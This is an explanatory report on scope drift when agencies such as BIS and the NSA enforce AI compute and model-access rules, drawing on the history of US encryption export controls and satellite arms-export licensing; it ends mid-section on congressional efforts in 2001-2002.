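# Scope drift when AI compute and model-access rules are enforced by agencies with a different mandate

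## What scope drift is and who enforces AI compute and model-access rules

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). About two weeks later the department relaxed the controls and the models came back online (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

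Few governments have an agency whose main job is to control AI. When they restrict powerful chips or models, they usually give the work to an office built for something else, such as licensing exports, gathering intelligence, supervising banks or protecting personal data. The office may enforce compute rules, which limit who may buy, rent or run large amounts of AI computing power, or model-access rules, which limit who may use, download or release an AI model. The office's mandate is the main job that lawmakers created it to do, and they fund and judge it on that work. Scope drift occurs when a rule expands beyond its original purpose, and one suspected cause is enforcement by an agency with a different mandate.

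### Reach and purpose

A rule's reach is the set of items, people and activities it covers. Its purpose is what its authors adopted it to achieve, as stated in the statute or founding document. Either can drift. For example, a government might require a license to sell powerful chips abroad because foreign armies could use them to design weapons. If officials later demand the same license before a university may teach a foreign student introductory programming, the rule's reach has grown past its purpose, because the course doesn't help any army. If they instead keep the same list of chips and buyers but begin refusing licenses to keep the foreign rivals of a domestic software company short of chips, the purpose has changed while the reach has stayed the same.

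The same officials might also start to approve sales they used to refuse, because the buyer's government has offered a trade concession. The rule would then be looser for exporters, but it would still have drifted, since it was adopted for defense and now serves trade bargaining. So a tally of approvals and refusals is poor evidence of whether a rule has drifted, and a rule that has become stricter has not necessarily done so.

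### Open widening, loophole-closing and misuse

Legislatures often widen rules in public, and this is not scope drift, because they are entitled to set the rules' purpose. In December 2022, Congress amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that authorizes BIS's rules. The act had let the president control what Americans do in relation to "foreign military intelligence services". Congress changed the phrase to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", which also covers whole armed forces and civilian spy agencies. Similarly, in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' use of controlled US technology over a network. Rozenshtein took the bill as a sign that existing law had not traditionally covered such use.

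Closing a loophole is harder to tell apart from drift. US rules restrict the shipment of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a data center in a third country. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this, with the stated aim of preventing circumvention of the existing restrictions through remote computing (BIS, 2026). If that is right, the rule extended the controls to cover evasion without changing their purpose. But officials have an interest in describing every extension this way, and BIS called the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*). A fair check is whether the new part covers anyone whom the original reason does not explain. The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand,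 none of which the original controls targeted. BIS's reason was a higher risk that buyers there would pass the chips on, which fits the old purpose if the risk is real.

Scope drift differs from plain misuse of power, which depends on motive. An official who uses a licensing power to punish a critic or reward a friend has a reason he could not state in public, and the practice may well end when he leaves. Officials who expand an agency's scope usually do so openly and defend it, and the expansion outlasts them. One act can be both misuse and drift. Rozenshtein noted that the June order could look, from Anthropic's side, like part of a vindictive campaign against the company. It could also be the start of a lasting practice of licensing AI models through export law. The two readings call for different remedies, and people who are angry about a decision tend to confuse them.

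### Layering, conversion and function creep

Rules can change without anyone repealing them. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen use the term layering for one way this happens, in which people add new rules to old ones and leave the old ones in place. Each addition may be small, but together they can amount to a large change. For example, conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pension schemes, so they added voluntary private pensions alongside them, hoping the balance would shift toward private pensions over time.

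Mahoney and Thelen use "conversion" to mean putting a rule to a new use without changing its text. The YMCA began as a mainly religious organization, and over a long period new leaders turned it into a general community one. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is a case closer to regulation. Congress created it in 1964 in a deliberately weak form, but its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, courts read the law broadly, and the weak rule became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Mahoney and Thelen conclude from this that the people who enforce a rule are often not the people who designed it, and that enforcers can weaken a rule through neglect or extend it.

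Mahoney and Thelen use "drift" differently. In their sense, a rule drifts when people leave it alone while circumstances change, as when Japan's governing party neglected to move parliamentary seats to the cities after voters had moved there. Scope drift requires somebody to act, and it mostly takes the form of layering or conversion. Layering leaves a dated amendment that an outsider can find, but conversion leaves the old text in place, so an outsider has to know how officials are using it.

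Writers on surveillance and data protection prefer the term function creep. A police DNA database is a typical example. Denmark's is now used in every type of police investigation, and a European treaty lets police forces across the EU order searches in it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analyzed it, and defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step looks like a small extension of the last, but the system ends up doing a different kind of thing. Koops also showed that people who use the term are claiming that the change is one of kind and ought to be debated.

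Scope drift differs from this because it applies to legal rules whether or not they involve data, and it can be sudden and visible, as the June order was. The term also implies less blame. The employment commission's stretching of its law still counts as scope drift, even though many people would consider it a good thing.

### How US export control works

For decades US export control lacked a stable legal basis. According to an overview on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, Congress let the Export Administration Acts of 1969 and 1979 lapse repeatedly, and presidents then relied mainly on a statute meant for national emergencies. ECRA gave a permanent legal basis to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS had developed over those years. The regulations deal largely with dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military, terrorist or law-enforcement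 ones, such as infrared sensors, laser welding tools and computer chips. Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, described balancing national security and export competitiveness as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive for decades, and BIS has to strike that balance in its daily work.

BIS considers what is being exported, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The control list covers the first of these by sorting items into numbered categories. An item's category and destination together determine whether the exporter needs a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular export. Advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them fall under 3A090 and 4A090. BIS added an entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, in January 2025 but never enforced it.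 It removed the entry in the November 2026 rule (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

End-use controls depend on what the buyer intends to do with an item, so they can cover items that the list does not restrict. One covers exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The November 2026 rule added another, for advanced chips going to any data center worldwide that would supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

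An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat the release as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign, so the rule mostly affects employees and students with temporary visas.

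Whether using a chatbot involves an export depends largely on the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that briefly seeing an item, or merely having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A chatbot's user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is doubtful that the user has received an export.

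An is-informed letter is a private letter in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for a given export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published proposal or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, and that broader public restrictions have often followed. The June order took the same form but covered all foreign nationals everywhere, an unprecedented breadth. Such letters lend themselves to conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, because officials can put an old regulation to a new use without changing its text, and outsiders may not learn of it for some time.

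Congress did write down what all this is for. Section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code sets the policy of using export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the economy, and "only to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms US security, or to further foreign policy significantly or meet international obligations. A longer list of purposes follows:

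- to keep items out of weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and deliberate attacks on critical infrastructure;
- to preserve US military superiority and strengthen the defense industrial base;
- to carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy;
- to meet international commitments and help NATO forces and other close allies work together;
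- to concentrate national security controls on core technologies that could pose a serious threat.

Another paragraph requires officials to continuously weigh the effect of the controls on American leadership in science and technology. The section ends by allowing the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the preceding ten paragraphs.

Read literally, that limit requires each control to serve every objective at once, which hardly any control could do. If serving one objective is enough, the limit excludes very little, because "to carry out the foreign policy of the United States" covers almost anything a president wants. ECRA alone is therefore a weak standard for judging drift. A better standard is the narrower reason BIS gives for a particular control, such as keeping chips from foreign military intelligence.

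Procedural rules do little to limit scope drift either. Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and defend the result in court if sued. Congress exempted export control from the provisions that impose these duties in section 4821 of the U.S. Code, with two exceptions elsewhere in the statute. The 1979 act had a similar exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explained in its Recommendation 91-2 that this exemption made licensing decisions final and barred courts from reviewing them. BIS still takes comments when it chooses to. The November 2026 rule took effect on publication, and the public then had 60 days to comment.

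Congress kept a right to be informed. The president must notify one committee in each chamber before amending the regulations and explain why, and the Commerce Department must report to Congress every year. An is-informed letter does not amend the regulations, so the plain wording does not require anyone to notify the committees before sending one.

### Which agencies hold the powers

BIS is the main enforcer of compute rules in the United States, and its mission statement puts economic objectives and American technology leadership next to national security. For new AI models, an executive order of June 2, 2026 gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems. The NSA's director determines which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the order's text in the Federal Register. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's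 AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body. Developers' participation is officially voluntary, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes that it is voluntary in practice. The order also gives the Treasury, whose main work is public finance, a role in a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does have AI as its main job, but it evaluates models and cannot restrict them. Elsewhere, Italy's data-protection authority has used privacy law against chatbots, and Malaysia's trade ministry is to make data centers disclose their imports of AI chips. China's government has a veto over which AI products citizens can use,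 according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The Cyberspace Administration, which mainly polices online content, runs the registration process there. The European Union is an exception, since the European Commission set up its AI Office specifically to supervise general-purpose models and other AI.

### Five questions for each case

The older regimes that resemble these differ in country, period and subject. The same five questions make them comparable.

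1. What was the purpose as written? Later speeches are weak evidence, because officials who have stretched a rule tend to remember its purpose generously.
2. Who enforced the rule, and what was their main job?
3. What did they add? It may be new items, people or activities, or a new end for the old ones.
4. Who decided to add it? The enforcer's name on a rule can mislead. BIS issued the rule of November 2026, but by its own account the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.
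5. What stopped or reversed it? A court, a legislature or an expiry date might do so, or the enforcer might simply retreat, as Commerce did over Anthropic's models. Sometimes the answer is that nothing did.

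## Export controls on encryption in the United States, 1976 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to the US National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), advanced encryption in the United States was used mainly by soldiers, diplomats and spies until the 1970s, and the NSA mostly decided policy on it. Then banks, software companies and private citizens began to want it too, but the law treated it as a weapon if they tried to sell or share it abroad.

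### A munition, on the NSA's advice

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department licensed exports of items on its Munitions List, which included software that could keep information secret. State officials relied on the NSA to judge how an export would affect national security. Exporters much preferred the Commerce Department's system for dual-use goods. Commerce had 120 days to decide, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreign firms already sold something equivalent. State had no deadline and could refuse a sale because it ran against the national interest, and exporters could not challenge the refusal in court.

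After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls served two purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, so that the NSA could keep reading foreign communications. They also let the government watch and influence what companies developed, since a firm that wanted to export had to show officials its product first. Ordinary commercial software mattered to the NSA because its analysts picked out items of interest from huge volumes of unencrypted traffic, and this would become far harder if most people encrypted by default, even weakly.

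Officials had put encryption on the Munitions List to protect the government's ability to eavesdrop, but the listing also made it subject to every sanction that applied to arms. The State Department sometimes used export licensing for these other purposes. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the department held up the export over China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

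The controls also spread to products that their text did not cover. State and the NSA claimed authority over programs that contained no encryption but had a socket into which a user could plug some. This was conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. Vendors disliked the practice but generally complied. Fear of the rules also extended their effect. Officials had exempted software that only checks a user's identity, which does not hinder eavesdropping, but most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for verifying users on a network, still removed all its encryption code, including the part that verified users.

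The controls did less harm to academic research. In the late 1970s an NSA employee, acting unofficially, warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. From 1980 cryptographers could voluntarily submit papers to the NSA for review before publication. The agency asked for few changes, and the National Research Council saw no lasting harm to research.

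### Key length and the 40-bit limit

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and anyone with enough computing power can break a cipher by trying every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to let mass-market programs with 40-bit keys move to Commerce's easier system. The National Research Council committee could find no analytical basis for the figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate also found one in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. That machine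 would have needed about 15 days to try every 40-bit key and, at the same speed, some 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the federal government had adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys.

No law limited the strength of encryption that Americans could buy or use at home. But American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions of a product cost much more than writing them. Many companies therefore sold everyone the version that would pass export review. Netscape, which then made the leading web browser, sold a boxed version in the United States with keys of up to 128 bits. Because foreigners could reach its free download, it limited that version to exportable strength. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide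 with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not bother.

The committee concluded that export controls had weakened many products sold inside the United States. The FBI told the committee in writing in December 1995 that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products at home. So a domestic police agency was benefiting from a rule meant to protect foreign intelligence. That explains why the Justice Department would want a say in export licensing, though the FBI's remark doesn't prove that anyone had kept the limit low to slow domestic encryption.

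### Zimmermann and the Clipper chip

Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their e-mail, and someone else posted it to an Internet discussion group. By 1993 Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for possible violations of export law, although he had told people not to download or use the program outside the United States. The Justice Department closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging him.

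The National Research Council committee thought the government's real worry was the number of users, since two copies of a good program abroad would do no harm but 20 million might. The regulations did not address how many people used a program, so officials relied on their broad wording, which extended rules written with arms dealers in mind to a man who gave software away. It was also unclear whether posting a program on an American computer counted as exporting it, and the committee found no formal document that settled the question.

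The Clipper chip came out of a dispute about who should set civilian standards. In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing DES products, which alarmed the banks that depended on them. Partly in response, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for civilian standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department body with a mandate to support business. The NSA kept an advisory role. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, which would have made lawful wiretaps on it useless.

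On April 16, 1993, the White House announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt calls with a secret NSA algorithm. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a means of recovering each chip's key for authorized wiretaps. Congress had moved the standards work to NIST, an agency with a commercial mandate, but in February 1994 NIST adopted the NSA's design as a voluntary standard. The National Research Council recorded that virtually every written comment NIST received had opposed it.

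The administration brought key escrow, the basis of Clipper, into export policy in August 1995, when it offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were "properly escrowed". Escrow would help the NSA as well as the police, so the controls still had a foreign-intelligence purpose. But officials were now also using export licenses to get companies to build in access for the police, which was not part of the original reason for the controls.

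### The National Research Council's advice

Kenneth Dam, a Chicago law professor, chaired the Council's committee and presented its study to reporters on May 30, 1996. His *Opening Statement* (1996) began with the danger that criminals and corporate spies would obtain private records and company secrets. The 13 of the committee's 16 members who had security clearances judged that the public could debate the issue properly without classified material.

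The committee partly accepted the government's case. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign firms offered general software with built-in encryption, so restricting American exports slowed the use of encryption everywhere. Many of the foreign stand-alone products the committee examined handled keys badly, and some allowed a key of a single character. But the major powers already used strong ciphers of their own, which American export rules could not restrict, and software crossed borders easily.

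In its recommendations the National Research Council advised the government to relax export controls progressively without abolishing them. It wanted three main changes:

- Products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, and officials should raise that threshold as computers improved.
- Approved companies should be able to buy stronger products if they agreed to hand over decrypted information on a lawful request.
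- The government should try out key escrow in its own offices and stop promoting it aggressively to everyone else.

The committee's doubts about escrow were mostly practical. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale, and the criminals with the most to hide could easily avoid it. The committee also did not want any law against using encryption within the United States. It wanted the government to keep some of its knowledge of the industry, so it proposed that exporters under the relaxed rules give officials their full technical specifications in confidence, including source code if necessary.

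The committee accepted that wider use of 56-bit keys abroad would prevent the NSA from reading some messages, and argued that keeping some controls would give the agency time to adjust. These views are the best public evidence for the government's position, because most of the members who endorsed them had seen at least some of the classified material and still thought the existing limit too strict.

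### The move to Commerce in 1996

The administration accepted part of this advice and attached a condition. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer of all but military encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce's control list. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) carried out the order on December 30. Exporters had wanted the transfer for years because Commerce had to give weight to trade.

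But Clinton removed several features that had made Commerce's system easier. His order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), suspended the duty to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. The accompanying White House memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), directed officials to treat posting encryption software on the Internet as an export unless the poster took adequate precautions to keep foreigners from obtaining it. If Congress later passed a law that gave the government too little control, encryption could go back on the Munitions List.

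The same order gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI and mainly prosecutes crimes, the right to review license applications for encryption. It also gave Justice a vote on the committees that settled disputed cases. Clinton explained the policy by citing international criminal organizations and the safety of Americans at home, as well as foreign policy and national security.

The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office now called BIS, set out the details in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). From January 1997 to the end of 1998, a company could export 56-bit products without a recovery feature if it submitted a plan to develop or market products that had one. The bureau defined a recovery product as one that let officials with legal authority read encrypted data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". It would renew the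 permission every six months if the company had met the milestones in its plan. The scheme resembled Clipper but left the keys with approved private agents, who could be the companies themselves.

The limit for these companies rose from 40 bits to 56, and the purpose of the control widened. Commerce officials added law enforcement to national security and foreign policy as interests the rules protected, and gave companies permission to export in return for changing what they developed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties campaign group, attacked key recovery in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) as a global surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards. Officials could answer that they would need legal authority to read anything.

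The White House wrote law enforcement goals into the policy before giving it to Commerce to administer, so Commerce's trade mandate does not explain this drift.

### Source code in court

About the only way to challenge a licensing decision in court was to claim a violation of the Constitution, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). Three men did so, arguing that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment.

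Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained working encryption code, and a disk with the same code. State allowed the book and refused the disk. Critics pointed out that terrorists could type in the code from the book. The National Research Council committee found some logic in the decision, since typing the code takes effort and introduces errors, but thought the regime looked ridiculous when pushed this far. On March 22, 1996, a federal district court in Washington dismissed Karn's suit. It held that the statute barred courts from reviewing the disk's listing as a munition, and that the government could regulate the code for what it did on a computer without violating free speech. In January 1997 the appeals court returned the case for reconsideration because control of encryption exports had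 moved to the Commerce Department.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. On August 25, 1997, after the transfer, she held that Commerce's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Two weeks later she suspended her injunction while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one on May 6, 1999. The government asked for a rehearing, and on September 30 Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered one before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department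 of Justice*. In October the government asked to postpone the argument, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's list of filings. The larger panel never decided the case, which the court returned to Judge Patel after Commerce changed its rules in January 2000.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1998 a district court ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. On April 4, 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It left the district court to decide whether the new export rules violated that protection.

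No ruling ended the controls, partly because the government kept changing them before the courts could finish. The 1996 transfer made Karn start over and forced Bernstein to add Commerce as a defendant, and the 2000 rule changed the controls again while Bernstein's and Junger's appeals were pending. A final victory would also have done little for software companies, because the cases were about source code and the companies mostly sold object code, the compiled form that only a machine reads.

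### What changed in January 2000

The administration announced a new policy on September 16, 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on January 14, 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to non-government buyers after a technical review, without a license for each sale. They could also export widely available retail products to government buyers. Programmers could post royalty-free open-source code online if they sent the bureau the web address or a copy. Exporters no longer had to promise key recovery, though the license exception for recovery products stayed in place.

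Most commercial products still needed the review before their first export, but a company could generally ship to non-government buyers 30 days after submitting a complete request. Some exports still required reports afterward. Exporters needed a license to sell foreign governments anything other than retail products and some source code, and the bureau said it might favor applications for civilian uses. Exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained banned. Later in 2000 the bureau stopped distinguishing between government and other buyers in the European Union and eight other countries.

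The controls that survived were close to the original purpose, because foreign governments are the natural targets of an agency that intercepts communications. The police purpose largely disappeared from the rules.

### Why the government gave way

The courts probably explain part of this. When the administration announced the new policy, the May 1999 ruling for Bernstein was still standing, and the officials drafting the rule knew that they might lose again. The ruling can explain the concession on source code, which appeared in a draft that the bureau sent to selected industry groups in January 2000, according to the Washington law firm Steptoe and Johnson (2000). But the judges had not considered compiled commercial products, so the ruling can't explain why the government freed those too.

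Industry pressure fits the commercial concessions better. Before 2000, the bureau had already made exceptions for banks, health care and online merchants, which all had an obvious need for secure transactions. However, the companies' figures for their losses were weak. In 1993 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The National Research Council committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. Companies were also afraid to complain publicly because the same officials would decide their next application.

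In 1996, foreign competition was still mostly a prospect. One survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, but Commerce and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. By 2000, officials were more concerned about competition. The European Union was considering letting encryption move freely among its members, and the Bureau of Export Administration promised that American exporters would not be disadvantaged if it did.

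Free software made the controls hard to enforce, because a program that volunteers copy from one computer to another has no exporter to apply for a license. The bureau acknowledged that it wrote the source code exemption partly with open-source development in mind. But the committee had judged in 1996 that free programs did little damage to interception, since they were awkward to use and large companies avoided them. The NSA had more to lose from encryption in ordinary commercial software, whose sellers had been asking for the change.

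## Commercial satellites under arms-export licensing, 1999 to 2014

Communications satellites moved from the State Department to Commerce in 1996, partly because manufacturers preferred an agency that had to consider trade. Encryption moved the same year, partly for the same reason. Two years later Congress ordered satellites back to State and took away the president's power to move them again. Because the product stayed much the same while the agency changed, the case helps show how much the agency matters.

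### From State to Commerce

Commercial communications satellites carry telephone calls, data and television, but some have features that armies also want, such as resistance to jamming. Fitting a satellite to its rocket also takes engineering skills that can be used to improve ballistic missiles, so the State Department licensed such satellites as munitions until 1992 for both reasons.

In 1988 President Reagan allowed Chinese rockets to launch American satellites because American launch sites could not meet the demand. Two years later President Bush ordered officials to take dual-use items off the Munitions List unless this would endanger significant security interests. In October 1992 State gave Commerce licensing authority over about half of commercial communications satellites. State kept authority over satellite parts and satellites with any of nine militarily sensitive features.

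In October 1995 the Secretary of State refused to transfer licensing of the remaining commercial satellites to the Commerce Department. Commerce appealed, and President Clinton overruled State in March 1996. In return, Commerce agreed to control exports of sensitive satellites to every destination and to let five agencies decide applications by majority vote.

Officials said that the move would change procedures but not which sales they approved. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, warned in *Export Controls* (1997) that the two agencies' different objectives might still affect which sales were approved. The choice of agency had already mattered in 1993, when the United States imposed sanctions on China over missile technology. State stopped approving satellites for China, but satellites under Commerce could still be exported. Even so, Schinasi told a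 Senate committee on GAO's behalf in *Export Controls* (1998) that neither agency had ever denied a license for a satellite launch, so the conditions attached to a license mattered more than the decision to grant it.

### The launch failures

A Chinese rocket exploded in January 1995 and destroyed a satellite built by Hughes, an American manufacturer. In February 1996 another Chinese rocket destroyed an Intelsat satellite built by Loral, a competitor of Hughes. Insurance companies wanted someone outside China to confirm that the Chinese had found the fault, so Loral formed a committee of engineers from several companies, including Hughes. The committee agreed with the Chinese that a solder joint had failed, and China received the committee's findings without approval from the US government.

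In April 1998 *The New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Loral denied giving China any significant technology. *China*, Kan's (2003) chronology for the Congressional Research Service, records that Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement in 2002 and that Hughes and Boeing agreed to pay $32 million the next year. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the long-range missiles China had already deployed. It thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more, but that information from the launches could improve China's missiles in the future.

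Critics blamed the transfer to Commerce, although Clinton announced it a month after the Intelsat explosion. Whichever agency licensed the satellite, engineers needed a State license to tell a launch company more than the basic facts needed to attach it to the rocket. The critics had a better argument about routine checks, because State had required a technical assistance agreement for each satellite it licensed and Commerce did not. These agreements let Defense officials see in advance what a company planned to disclose.

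Congress decided to return satellite licensing to the State Department before the Cox report was finished, though people often trace the decision to that report. In May 1998 the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. In September House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban and agreed to the licensing transfer. Clinton signed the act on October 17, saying he "strongly opposed" the change. The House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox approved its classified report that December and published a version in May 1999, two months after the transfer took effect.

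### What Congress ordered

In the annual defense act, *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, Congress moved "all satellites and related items" then on Commerce's list to the Munitions List, effective March 15, 1999. The Departments of Defense and State, in *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), observed that these were the only dual-use items the law required officials to treat as weapons. For anything else, the president could choose between State and Commerce.

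The White House reportedly drafted an order to give Commerce a continuing role, perhaps with a right to appeal State's decisions. The chairmen of six congressional committees warned Clinton against it. State's plan for the transfer let Commerce comment on applications but not block them.

The act also added rules for launches in countries that were neither NATO members nor other major allies. The Defense Department had to approve a plan for protecting the technology and monitor the whole launch, including technical discussions, at the exporter's expense. Americans needed a State Department license to help investigate a failed launch, the kind of help Loral's committee had given.

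### Arms licensing for a commercial product

State's rules applied to a controlled part even after a foreign company had built it into something else, which export lawyers call the see-through rule. Commerce normally let a foreign manufacturer resell a satellite without American permission if controlled American parts made up less than 25% of its value. State had no such threshold, so a French company that used one controlled American connector needed State's permission to sell the finished satellite to another country. State's rules also covered any part that a manufacturer had modified in any way for a commercial satellite. According to the Departments of Defense and State, no other country with a space industry controlled so many parts or claimed authority over the resale of foreign satellites that contained them.

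Technical information counted as a munition too. American engineers needed an agreement approved by State before they could discuss detailed designs with a foreign customer. In fiscal 2000, State took more than 60 days to review 57% of such agreements across all munitions, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2001). Foreign insurers, who need technical data to judge the risk of a launch, could receive controlled data only with State's approval.

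Universities encountered the controls mostly through deemed exports to foreign students and colleagues. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) drew on a survey of 3,780 organizations, including 46 universities that used the export control system. About 28% of those universities had changed their research spending because of export controls, compared with 9% of companies. One university said it could no longer launch educational payloads on foreign rockets because its partners abroad refused to deal with State's rules. The survey also covered Commerce's rules, so State's rules did not cause all of these effects.

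### License times and lost sales

In fiscal 2000, license applications on which State consulted others took 91 days on average, compared with 54 days for those that Commerce referred to other agencies. State's average for all applications was lower than Commerce's, 46 days to 50, but State decided two-thirds of its applications without consulting anyone else. People who wanted to keep satellites at State cited the overall averages. Space systems were among State's slowest categories. State had 23 licensing officers for about 46,000 applications, while Commerce had 51 for about 11,000. GAO later found that State had no formal guidelines on which offices needed to see an application.

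Estimates of American manufacturers' losses depend on the measure used. BIS found in 2007 that the American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue had fallen from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, compared American and European orders for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, and found that the American share fell from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000. The association was lobbying at the time to return satellite licensing to the Commerce Department, and its comparison began in the year the American share peaked.

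A market downturn explains little of the association's figures. American companies won 19 orders in 1997 and 13 in 2000, which implies that total orders rose from about 25 to 29. The slump came afterward, when commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. It probably explains much of the later fall in American sales, but it would not have changed the American share if it had reduced all manufacturers' sales by the same proportion. It could explain part of the 22-point fall in share that BIS estimated if American manufacturers' usual customers cut back more than others, but neither estimate separates the effect of the slump from that of the controls.

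BIS also estimated that State's process cost companies an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. In the later survey, companies estimated that all space export controls cost them between $988 million and $2 billion in total from 2009 to 2012. These were the companies' own guesses, but they suggest losses of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, another trade group, claimed a loss of $21 billion, according to a statement carried by Space War. At BIS's rate for 2003 to 2006, losses would take about 36 years to reach that total.

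Foreign manufacturers began advertising satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts subject to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations. One American company told BIS that a foreign competitor had developed such a satellite so that customers could launch it on China's Long March rocket. The controls gave foreign companies a reason to help China's launch business, though without American know-how. China launched no commercial satellites from 2000 to 2002, so Congress may have got some of what it wanted in the early years, though sanctions over China's missile exports also kept American satellites off Chinese rockets from September 2001.

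### How Congress narrowed the controls

Representatives Howard Berman and Dana Rohrabacher tried in 2001 to return licensing of most satellites to Commerce, while leaving launches from China with State. The House International Relations Committee agreed, but the Armed Services Committee removed the provision in 2002, and the full House never voted on the bill.

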